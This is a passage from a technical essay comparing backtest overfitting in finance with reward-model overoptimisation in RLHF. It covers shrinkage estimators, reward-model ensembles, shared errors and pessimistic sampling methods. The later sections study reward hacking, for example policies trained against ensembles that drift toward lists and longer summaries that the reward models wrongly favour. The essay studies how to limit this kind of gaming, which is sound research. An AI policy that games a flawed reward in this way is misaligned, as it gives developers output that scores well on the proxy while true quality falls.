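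The same calculation works for checkpoints that people have judged. Suppose 20 checkpoints have an average win rate of 52% against the starting policy, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the best has 58%. If each was judged on 400 prompts, the noise is 2.5 points, s is 0.34, and the best checkpoint's estimated win rate is about 54%. If a reward model does the judging, the calculation doesn't correct for the reward model's own errors, and neither does a threshold.

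### Empirical Bayes

James–Stein shrinkage is a simple case of empirical Bayes, a method that first estimates the distribution of true values from all the scores and then applies Bayes' rule to each score. When the noise is normal, a result called Tweedie's formula gives the answer from the distribution of scores alone. Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, use it in this form:

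expected true value = score + noise variance × slope of ln f at that score

Here f is the density of scores across all candidates. Among high scores, higher ones are rarer, so the slope of log f is negative there and the estimate is below the score. If the scores in the example are normally distributed, the slope at 1.8 is −1.7/0.49 = −3.47. The formula gives 1.8 − 0.25 × 3.47 = 0.93, almost the same as James–Stein.

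The two methods differ when the scores are not normally distributed. If very high scores are more common than they would be under a normal distribution, the slope is gentler and a very high score needs less correction. This reasoning assumes that the noise is normal, in which case a surplus of extreme scores is evidence of real skill. It does not apply to a reward model with heavy-tailed errors, because the errors themselves may produce the extreme scores.

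### Which estimate works best

James and Stein's formula reduces the total squared error over all the strategies, but an investor cares about the winner, which is the least typical of them. Pav therefore tested nine estimators on winners alone. Each simulation drew true Sharpe ratios for 10, 100 or 1,000 strategies, generated two to eight years of daily returns, picked the strategy with the highest measured ratio and compared the nine estimates with that strategy's true ratio. The true ratios had a standard deviation of up to 1 and were normally distributed, uniformly distributed or split between two values, one good and one bad.

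A second test measured how well each estimator compares the winners of different searches. Pav imagines one researcher, Alice, who tries many different ideas, and another, Bob, who tries a few variants of one. Each reports a winner, and an employer wants to know whose is better. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that an estimator puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

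| Estimator | Method | Independent returns | Correlation of 0.75 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James–Stein | Shrinks every lead by the same fraction | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| GMLEB | Empirical Bayes with no assumed shape for the true values | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| SURE | Subtracts a fixed amount, chosen to minimise the estimated total error | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Expected maximum | Subtracts m(N) times the noise | 0.45 | 0.31 |
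| Empirical Bayes threshold | Assumes that many strategies are merely average | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Polyhedral median | Uses only the gap between the best and second-best scores | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Polyhedral maximum likelihood | Uses the same gap | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Raw Sharpe ratio | No correction | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Average of all strategies | Ignores the winner's score | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With independent returns, James–Stein ranked about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with about 57% for the raw Sharpe ratio. Much of this advantage comes from adjusting for backtest length, because short backtests produce high raw ratios by luck. When every search had eight years of data, the correlations were 0.74 for James–Stein and 0.62 for the raw ratio.

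James–Stein also had the lowest error and almost no bias when true Sharpe ratios were normally distributed, because shrinking every lead by the same fraction is correct in that case. It did worse when the true ratios took only two widely separated values. Suppose half of 100 strategies have a true ratio of 1 and half have −1, with four years of data. The winner's measured ratio averages about 2.1. James–Stein reduces this only to 1.7, because it shrinks scores less when they are widely spread. Subtracting the expected maximum gives about 0.9, closer to the true value of 1. If the true ratios were normally distributed with the same spread, subtracting the expected maximum would give 1.55, although the winner's true ratio would average 2.25.

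When strategies' returns are highly correlated, Pav's version of James–Stein makes the opposite error and shrinks the scores too much. Less of the spread between the scores is noise, but the formula still uses the full noise variance. If the returns in the opening example had a correlation of 0.75, the variance of the noise separating the strategies would be 0.0625 instead of 0.25, and the winner's estimate should be 1.59, not 0.94. Pav left this adjustment for a later version and recommends using the raw ratio when correlations are known to be very high. They probably are when a researcher tests hundreds of settings of one rule.

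### From backtest to live trading

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 rule-based strategies that banks sell to investors. They found that the Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73% once the strategies went live, and they linked the fall to the strategies' complexity. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, reports median Sharpe ratios of 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 in live trading for products from 15 investment banks between 2005 and 2015.

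Luck could explain the whole gap of 0.89. According to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the average backtest covered 10.7 years, so the standard error of a Sharpe ratio was about 0.31. The gap is 2.9 times that, roughly what a bank would get by trying 350 independent versions of equal merit and selling the best. Nobody outside the banks knows how many versions they tried, and a change in the markets could also have produced the gap.

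The average fall across all bank products may have been larger. Suhonen and his co-authors chose their 215 strategies from a database of about 3,000, keeping those with enough data. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports a 90% fall for strategies that banks had since retired.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, examined 888 trading algorithms that users wrote on Quantopian, an online platform for testing strategies. Each had at least six months of results from after its user finished it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, and the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for users who had run more backtests.

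The 2.5% figure would be low even without overfitting, because six months of returns are a poor measure of skill. The standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over that period is about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only 11% of the variation over six months, and a four-year backtest without overfitting would explain about 6%. The link between the number of backtests and the size of the gap between backtested and later performance is better evidence of overfitting.

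Published strategies have kept more of their performance. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 of them and kept the 60 whose Sharpe ratio in the original period was at least 0.3. After publication the ratio fell by 43% on average. The loss was roughly proportional to the original ratio, and the original t-ratio predicted the percentage lost only weakly. This fits James–Stein shrinkage, which removes a similar share of every strategy's lead, better than it fits Harvey and Liu's haircut, which removed 62% from one strategy and 9% from another. The comparison is only rough, though, because the 43% includes losses from every cause.

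Falck and his co-authors then looked for characteristics that predicted the loss. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in loss between strategies, and the loss grew by 5 percentage points with each later year. Three signs of overfitting explained another 15%: the number of operations needed to calculate the trading signal, and the sensitivity of the Sharpe ratio to leaving out either a random tenth of the stocks or the most influential 0.1% of observations. Measures of how easily other investors could copy the trade added almost nothing. The effect of publication year is hard to interpret because later researchers may have searched harder and later investors may have copied published ideas faster.

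*How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2019) shows that the usual rule of halving a backtest's Sharpe ratio can be about right even without a large search. In the paper's model, a researcher has a sound strategy but may present it only if its backtest reaches a Sharpe ratio of, say, 0.7. If it falls short, the researcher tweaks it until it passes, and each tweak reverses the strategy's positions in a small part of the history.

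If a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and is tested on 20 years of data, its backtest exceeds the required 0.7 only 19% of the time, so the researcher usually has to tweak it. When the tweaks reverse 5% of the history, a tweaked strategy has a true ratio of 0.45 and the average over all the strategies presented is 0.46, so the tweaks do little damage. Most of the gap between the backtested and true ratios arises because the investment committee sees only backtests above 0.7.

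More data would not close this gap if the researcher never gave up. Even with a very long history, the backtest would show at least 0.7 for a strategy worth 0.45, a ratio of 1.56, although the researcher would need many more attempts to reach 0.7.

### Luck and later changes in the market

Shrinkage only estimates the loss due to chance (S − L), not the loss due to changed conditions (L − U). For published strategies, the timing of the drop in performance helps to separate the two.

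Chen and Zimmermann (2022) point out in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* that the returns of published strategies have almost no correlation from one quarter to the next, so the effect of luck should disappear as soon as the original sample ends. Yet in their data on 207 published predictors, average returns declined gradually and were about 25% lower after three years, 40% lower after five and 50% lower after ten. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 percentage points of the 50% decline to selection and the other 38 to real changes in expected returns.

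The 12 points come from a shrinkage estimate because the fall before publication is too imprecise to use alone. McLean and Pontiff measured that fall at 26%, over a period averaging less than five years, and Chen and Zimmermann put its standard error at about 10 percentage points. The 26% is also only an upper bound on the selection effect, so the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from zero to 46%.

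There is good evidence that investors traded on the published findings. McLean and Pontiff found that trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication, as did short selling of the stocks the strategies bet against. The strategies' returns also began to move more closely with those of other published strategies. Returns after publication were lower where the stocks were cheap to trade, which would make the strategies easier for competitors to copy.

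Chen and Dim put more weight on information technology as a cause. They formed portfolios from thousands of computer-generated strategies, most of which had probably never appeared in a journal, and found that these too earned most of their returns before 2004. McLean and Pontiff's estimate held after they controlled for general trends over time, so both causes may have operated. A shrinkage formula applied to the original data could not have allowed for either one.

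### Are most published factors false?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Of 296 published factors that had passed an ordinary significance test, 158 failed after a Bonferroni correction and 142 after Holm's. With the BHY method, 132 failed at a false discovery rate of 1% and 80 at 5%.

Chen and Zimmermann object that a factor can fail a strict test and still be real. They estimate instead how large the true effects are. In their simplest model, a published t-ratio is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus a standard normal error. True effects across all the ideas that researchers try are normal with a mean of zero and an unknown standard deviation σ, and journals publish only t-ratios above 2. The expected true effect behind a published t-ratio is then

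(1 − 1/(1 + σ²)) × t

Unpublished results don't appear in this formula because publication depends only on t. They still matter for estimating σ, which Chen and Zimmermann infer from the distribution of published t-ratios. Of the 207 published t-ratios, 74 exceed 4 and 26 exceed 6, whereas nearly all would lie just above 2 if σ were zero. The best fit is a σ of about 3, so published t-ratios are too high by only 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the opening example, σ was about 1 in the same units, so half of the winner's lead disappeared.

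Chen and Zimmermann calculate that shrinkage is about 13% after allowing for publication bias. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen reached a similar figure with a different model and different data. Chen and Zimmermann also simulated the model that Harvey, Liu and Zhu had fitted. It too implies shrinkage of 13%, with only 6.3% of published factors false. It also implies that 81% of the factors with t-ratios between 1.96 and the stricter cutoff of 3 are real.

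Chen and Zimmermann are right that the counts of failed tests don't support the word "most". But these recalculations come from one side of the dispute, and the estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. All three models must infer unpublished results from published ones. Chen and Zimmermann cite a standard error of about 1 for the cutoff that a 5% false discovery rate requires. Their estimate of that cutoff from Harvey, Liu and Zhu's model is 2.3, so a cutoff of 3 is well within the margin of error.

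The simple model also assumes that researchers select results but do not tweak them. If they adjust a strategy until its t-ratio looks good, as in the model by Rej and his co-authors, the errors are no longer normally distributed. The best reply to this objection comes from strategies that nobody selected. Yan and Zheng built 18,113 strategies mechanically from company accounts, and 8.4% had t-ratios above 4 or below -4, compared with the 0.006% expected by chance. Overlap between the strategies makes the 8.4% less precise but doesn't raise its expected value, so at least some accounting data must have predicted returns.

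Investors may not be able to use even a real effect. Chen and Zimmermann report that weighting stocks by company size, which reduces the influence of small and illiquid stocks, lowers average returns by roughly 35%. They treat this drop as a question of what to measure, not as publication bias.

The 10% shrinkage doesn't carry over to other kinds of research either. Chen and Zimmermann looked at attempts to predict the return of the whole stock market. Of 21 predictors that had worked in the original papers, only 10 had the same sign when other researchers repeated the tests, and none was significant at the 1% level. The 73% fall for bank products also suggests that a correction based on journal articles would be far too small for those products.

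### Using empirical Bayes to choose strategies

Chen and Dim tested empirical Bayes on about 136,000 strategies that they had not selected for past success. Some used ratios from company accounts, some used past returns, and some sorted stocks by the letters in their ticker symbols, which should not predict returns. Each type came in two versions, one with equal amounts invested in every stock and one weighted by company size, making six families. Every year from 1983, they used the previous 20 years of data to estimate the distribution of true performance in each family, predicted each strategy's return, and compared the prediction with the actual return in the following year.

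The predictions were accurate up to 2004. Chen and Dim divided each family into 20 groups by past return, and almost all of the 120 groups earned returns within two standard errors of the prediction. Some groups of ticker strategies had past returns of up to 4% a year, and the method correctly predicted that these would fall to almost zero. For size-weighted accounting strategies, it reduced extreme returns of −8% and 9% to about −3% and 2%. It left the equally weighted accounting strategies almost unchanged, because their t-ratios were far more spread out than chance would produce.

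After 2004 the predictions for that last family were much too optimistic. The method still relied on 20 years of data, mostly from before investors could easily get company accounts online. It corrected for luck but could not account for that change in advance.

Group averages can also hide errors at the very top. Chen and Dim list the 20 strategies with the highest predicted Sharpe ratios in three different years, together with their later results. Averaging those lists gives:

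| Strategies chosen in | Average predicted Sharpe ratio | Average later Sharpe ratio | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.34 | 0.86 | 1994–2003 |
| 2003 | 1.42 | 0.89 | 2004–2013 |
| 2013 | 1.18 | 0.19 | 2014–2020 |

The top strategies did worse than predicted in all three periods, including the one before 2004. A Sharpe ratio measured over ten years has a standard error of about 0.32, and many strategies in each list are closely related, so chance could explain much of the first two shortfalls. Chance is less likely to explain the third.

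Strict thresholds would have discarded most of the useful strategies. Across the families, five groups earned at least 3% a year out of sample. The BHY method at a 1% false discovery rate picked out only one of them, and a method by Romano and Wolf that limits the risk of many false discoveries picked out three. Storey's method picked out four. It resembles BHY but multiplies p-values by the estimated share of strategies that have no skill, which is at most 1, instead of by about 10, as BHY does for this many strategies.

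However, empirical Bayes did little to improve the choice of strategies. The 1% with the highest predicted Sharpe ratios earned 5.70% a year out of sample before trading costs, and the 1% with the highest raw ratios earned 5.72%. Published strategies earned 5.88%. Chen and Dim prove that the predicted and raw ratios select the same strategies when all the raw ratios are equally noisy and every strategy good enough to be selected comes from families with the same distribution of true performance. This was nearly the case for the top 1%, since 91% of the strategies that empirical Bayes selected came from a single family.

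The correction helped slightly when the selection was wider and more families could qualify. The top 5% earned 4.03% a year with it and 3.72% without, and the top 10% earned 2.77% and 2.61%. The ranking changed there because empirical Bayes discounts a ticker strategy more heavily than an accounting strategy with the same past return.

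## Penalising rewards that are uncertain

When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage improves the forecasts but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the choice doesn't change. When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which candidate ranks first.

Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Response A has a score of 3 with a noise variance of 3, and response B has a score of 2.2 with a noise variance of 0.5. The formula for regressional Goodhart, with each response's own noise, gives

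A: 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75

B: 2.2 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 1.47

B is the better choice, although A has the higher score. If both scores had a noise variance of 3, the estimates would be 0.75 for A and 0.55 for B, and A would be the better choice.

Many methods for reward models subtract a penalty of λ times the noise variance instead of shrinking the score. B overtakes A once λ exceeds 0.32. A penalty is only a rough substitute for shrinkage, because it lowers an uncertain score that is below average, whereas shrinkage raises it. The shrunk score is already the best estimate of the true reward, so subtracting a penalty from it makes the choice safer but lowers the average reward.

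Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulated a policy that chooses among three responses, where the worst response had by far the noisiest score. A policy that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that allowed for it. Allowing for noise helps most when the noise is very unequal. In another simulation, ignoring it made the variance of the results across runs 16 times as large when noise variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only 1.5 times as large when they ranged from 3 to 10.

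### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often estimate the noise in a reward model's scores by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores differ. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for a simple answer about who created Superman varied widely.

Three common ways to combine the scores can rank the same responses differently. Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and all give response B a score of 1. A has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1, but B has the higher minimum, 1 to −1, and the higher mean minus half the variance, 1 to 0.68.

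Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Let p be the distribution of the ensemble's scores for a response. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value the adversary can reach, including this payment, is

−β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]

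This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, that expression can be far too low. With β = 0.1, it gives response A a value of −5.8, lower than any of the five scores, while the full formula gives −0.84.

Hahami and colleagues also calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%. Even if the errors are independent and normal, about one response in 100 will have an estimated variance below 8% of the true value. A search over many responses will find some on which the models agree by chance, so the penalty is also subject to the winner's curse.

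Early experiments with ensembles were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) labelled comparisons with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and trained five small proxies on them. The proxies differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong. Overoptimisation did not occur in best-of-N with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy.

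In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty added. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to eliminate overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues got less favourable results with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. On ordinary held-out comparisons, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, which suggests they also shared more errors.

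Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better for the same reason. In a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the best-of-N summaries they selected above those from the starting policy 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for an average single reward model. Taking the mean of the members' scores usually worked at least as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

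None of the ensembles eliminated overoptimisation. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement between them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

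### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared errors make disagreement misleading. Let each of J reward models have an error C + U, where C is the same for all of them and U is separate for each. If these parts are independent,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(C) + Var(U)/J

expected disagreement = Var(U) × (J − 1)/J

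Averaging reduces only the separate errors, and those are also all that disagreement measures. The earlier best-of-100 example, where true rewards and each reward model's errors have a variance of 1, shows the result:

| Reward models | Expected disagreement | True reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1.77 |
| Five, with independent errors | 0.8 | 2.29 |
| Five, with half the error variance shared | 0.4 | 1.98 |
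| Unlimited number, with half the error variance shared | 0.5 | 2.05 |

The five models with shared errors disagree half as much as the five with independent errors, yet they choose worse responses. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for policies optimised with a KL penalty. As an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimised against the average of all such reward models, including any bias they share.

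No calculation on the ensemble's own scores can reveal C. Suppose every member adds a point for lists. The scores would be the same if people really valued lists that much, so we need outside evidence to tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab warn that errors in that evidence can look like shared errors in the ensemble. They recommend using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge.

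Some errors that reward models share come from chance. The five proxies in Coste and colleagues' experiment all learned from the same comparisons, so any misleading pattern in that sample could affect all of them. Disagreement between such models reflects randomness in training, but may leave out much of the finite-data error, S − L, as well as the errors that more data would not remove.

### Inference-time pessimism

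Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the damage without estimating the error of each response. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the starting policy's responses. For any other policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average size of error under π ≤ ε√C(π)

where C(π) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of how many times likelier π makes them than the starting policy does. For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the bound grows roughly with √N. It covers errors from any cause, including those that every reward model shares.

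For an ideal policy, C measures how well the starting policy already covers good responses. If 10% of the starting policy's answers are correct and the ideal policy gives only those, in the same proportions, C is 10. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every method falls short of the ideal policy by at least a quarter of ε√C. Best-of-N can fall short by more, in proportion to ε^(2/3), even with the best N.

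Their algorithm, inference-time pessimism, multiplies the starting probability of each response by

max(0, (score − c)/β)

The developer sets β, and the algorithm chooses c so that the probabilities sum to 1. It draws N responses, estimates c from their scores, then accepts or rejects responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be accepted. If four equally likely responses score 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and β is 0.2, then c is 0.5. The algorithm returns the top response 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5% of the time, whereas best-of-N with a large N would almost always return the top one.

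Under a KL penalty, a response's probability can grow exponentially with its score. Here it grows only linearly, so β limits how much likelier any response can become. Once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

This bound doesn't grow with N, so drawing more samples can't push performance below the guaranteed level. The best β is about ε/√C, but a developer usually knows neither ε nor C.

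The researchers tested the algorithm on three sets of problems with checkable answers, using four reward models. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the starting policy, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples. The first figure in each pair is for inference-time pessimism and the second is for best-of-N.

| Problems | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
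| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-N did worse than the starting policy. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. A well-chosen cap on N might have achieved much of the same gain.

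### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that inference-time pessimism is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly. Their method, caution, instead gives each response its own penalty. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network should make larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the reward. Training requires no labels of which responses are correct.

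They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter language model and scored them with OASST. They trained the prediction network only on answers to GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, the number of answers sampled per problem, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Choose by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
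| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall in accuracy on GSM8K. But ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar answer did almost as well there, and better on the other two sets. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferring typical answers rather than from correcting the rewards. Some of the improvement may have come from formatting. On one GSM8K problem, the reward model gave a very high reward to a long, wrong answer that was not in the required format, and the penalty moved it close to last among 1,000 answers. On another, it raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first.

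The penalty also doesn't estimate the reward model's error. Larger prediction networks reproduced the internal features more accurately, but penalties based on them gave lower accuracy, apparently because these networks also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. The developer therefore has to find a suitable network and penalty weight by trial, though several weights worked well on GSM8K.

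Penalising uncertain rewards can correct errors that arise when a policy moves away from familiar responses. These errors belong to L − U. The penalty can't correct a reward model that overrates something common, such as flattery, because flattering answers would look familiar.

### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) varies the amount of pessimism from prompt to prompt. It scales scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates how common scores near the maximum are. In Hsu, Lei and Chen's model, the probability that a score is within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 2, 32% of responses score above 0.9, while with κ = 0.1 only one in ten billion does. They call the first case heavy-tailed, which here means that top scores are common, not that the reward model makes extreme errors.

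To estimate κ, the method takes the K highest scores, where K is about √N, and compares their distances from 1 with that of the next score down. If the three highest scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96 and K is 2, the distances are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, so

κ = (ln(0.04/0.01) + ln(0.04/0.02))/2 = 1.04

The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value. A response's weight grows exponentially with its score when α is near 1, as in soft best-of-N, and linearly when α is near 2. With κ₀ = 0.1, the example gives α = 1.91, so the weights would grow almost linearly and favour high-scoring responses less strongly.

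In tests with up to 1,024 samples, the true reward from best-of-N often fell as N grew, while the true reward from inference-time pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached higher true rewards than pessimism. However, Hsu and colleagues omit the cutoff c from the pessimistic rule, so a score of 1 gets at most twice the weight of a score of 0.5. If they used this version in the tests, the original algorithm, which can exclude the lower-scoring response completely, may not level off early.

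The method doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy. Top scores may be common because a question is easy or because the reward model overrates many answers, and κ can't be used to tell which. In most of the tests, the researchers set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts, so about half the prompts got an α above 1.5, however reliable the reward model was. The researchers add that the estimate of κ can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples.

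### How close these methods are to shrinkage

The variance penalty is closest to the correction an investor would make for backtests of different lengths. It estimates the noise in each score separately and can rank a reliable response above a higher-scoring but uncertain one. Caution can also change the ranking, but it measures unfamiliarity instead of noise.

Inference-time pessimism and Best-of-Tails always favour higher-scoring responses, but they reduce risk by spreading probability over several of them. This is more like dividing money among the best few strategies than shrinking their estimated returns.

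Shrinkage can also happen during reward model training. If a response appears in only one comparison and wins, standard training can keep raising its reward without limit, because a larger reward gap always fits that one label better. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) prevents this by gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predicted probabilities. Rewards for rarely seen responses then stay close to their starting values, much as James–Stein shrinkage keeps noisy Sharpe ratios close to the average.

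Any correction that varies between responses needs a reliable estimate of each one's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of the uncertainty ranges until they contain a chosen share of the true values in separate data. It reports better-calibrated rewards and less overoptimisation on three datasets. But the standard guarantee of conformal prediction applies only to responses like those in the separate data, and optimisation produces responses unlike them.

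### What a penalty costs when the reward model is right

If the reward model is accurate, any variation in the penalty acts as noise. Suppose a perfect reward model scores 100 responses whose true rewards have a variance of 1. Choosing the highest-scoring response gives an average true reward of 2.51. If the developer subtracts a normally distributed penalty that also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality, the average falls to 1.77. That is as bad as using a reward model whose errors vary as much as the true rewards. The loss is larger if the best answers are the most unusual.

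Inference-time pessimism has a different drawback, which is that it limits true reward even when the reward model is accurate. If an accurate model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1, the algorithm's average true reward is about 0.85, however many responses it samples. Best-of-6 does about as well, and best-of-100 reaches 0.99. A smaller β would reduce this loss but give less protection if the reward model were wrong.

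## Predicting how far a reward model can be optimised

Developers usually have to measure true reward along the way to find the best number of samples or the right point to stop training, and each measurement takes new human judgements or checkable answers. They would need fewer of these measurements if they could predict the limit from the number of comparisons M or from the reward model's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark.

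### How much gain the comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from an idealised model. It has a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The dataset compares M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and each label shows which response has the higher reward. However the optimised policy uses these labels, it satisfies

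gain in average true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(D, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The part with D is the earlier bound σ√(2D). The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws.

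Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which needs at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy draws up to e^D of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and returns the best. For large M and D, its gain is about σ√(2 × min(D, ln(p√(2M)))). Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so this gain differs from the limit by a factor of about √2 at most. If the labels are noisy, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won, and the same result holds once M is large enough.

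With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the policy picks the best of about 775 responses and gains 3.2σ, while the upper limit is 5.2σ. The gain grows very slowly, in line with √(ln M), so doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons support would take 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that D should grow in line with ln M. Slower growth leaves some of the possible gain unused, and faster growth risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, D is about ln N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to M according to the upper limit, or to √M according to the construction. If the best N were 50 with 10,000 comparisons, it would be between about 160 and 500 with 100,000. The developer still has to measure the best N once, because the rule gives only its rate of growth.

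The theorem alone doesn't imply the warning about overoptimisation. An ideal reward model in this setting would give an average score to any response that the comparisons don't include, so the true reward would level off as D grew. The true reward would fall only if the reward model gave high scores to those responses.

### Testing the scaling law

Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300 pairs of responses for each of up to 1,000 prompts, giving a maximum of 300,000 comparisons. They varied M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N up to 8,192, where D is about 8 nats.

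They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they also added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

Each fit used ten values of M and had the form a + b × f(M). The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that the fitted curve explains, for four of the ten settings:

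| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √(ln M) from ln M much less clearly. The two fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, and ln M is slightly ahead when labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fits significantly better. The two are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) deviates from a straight line in ln M by at most about 4% of its range between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues didn't try any curve that levels off, so the fits can't show whether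 the gain would keep growing beyond 300,000 comparisons.

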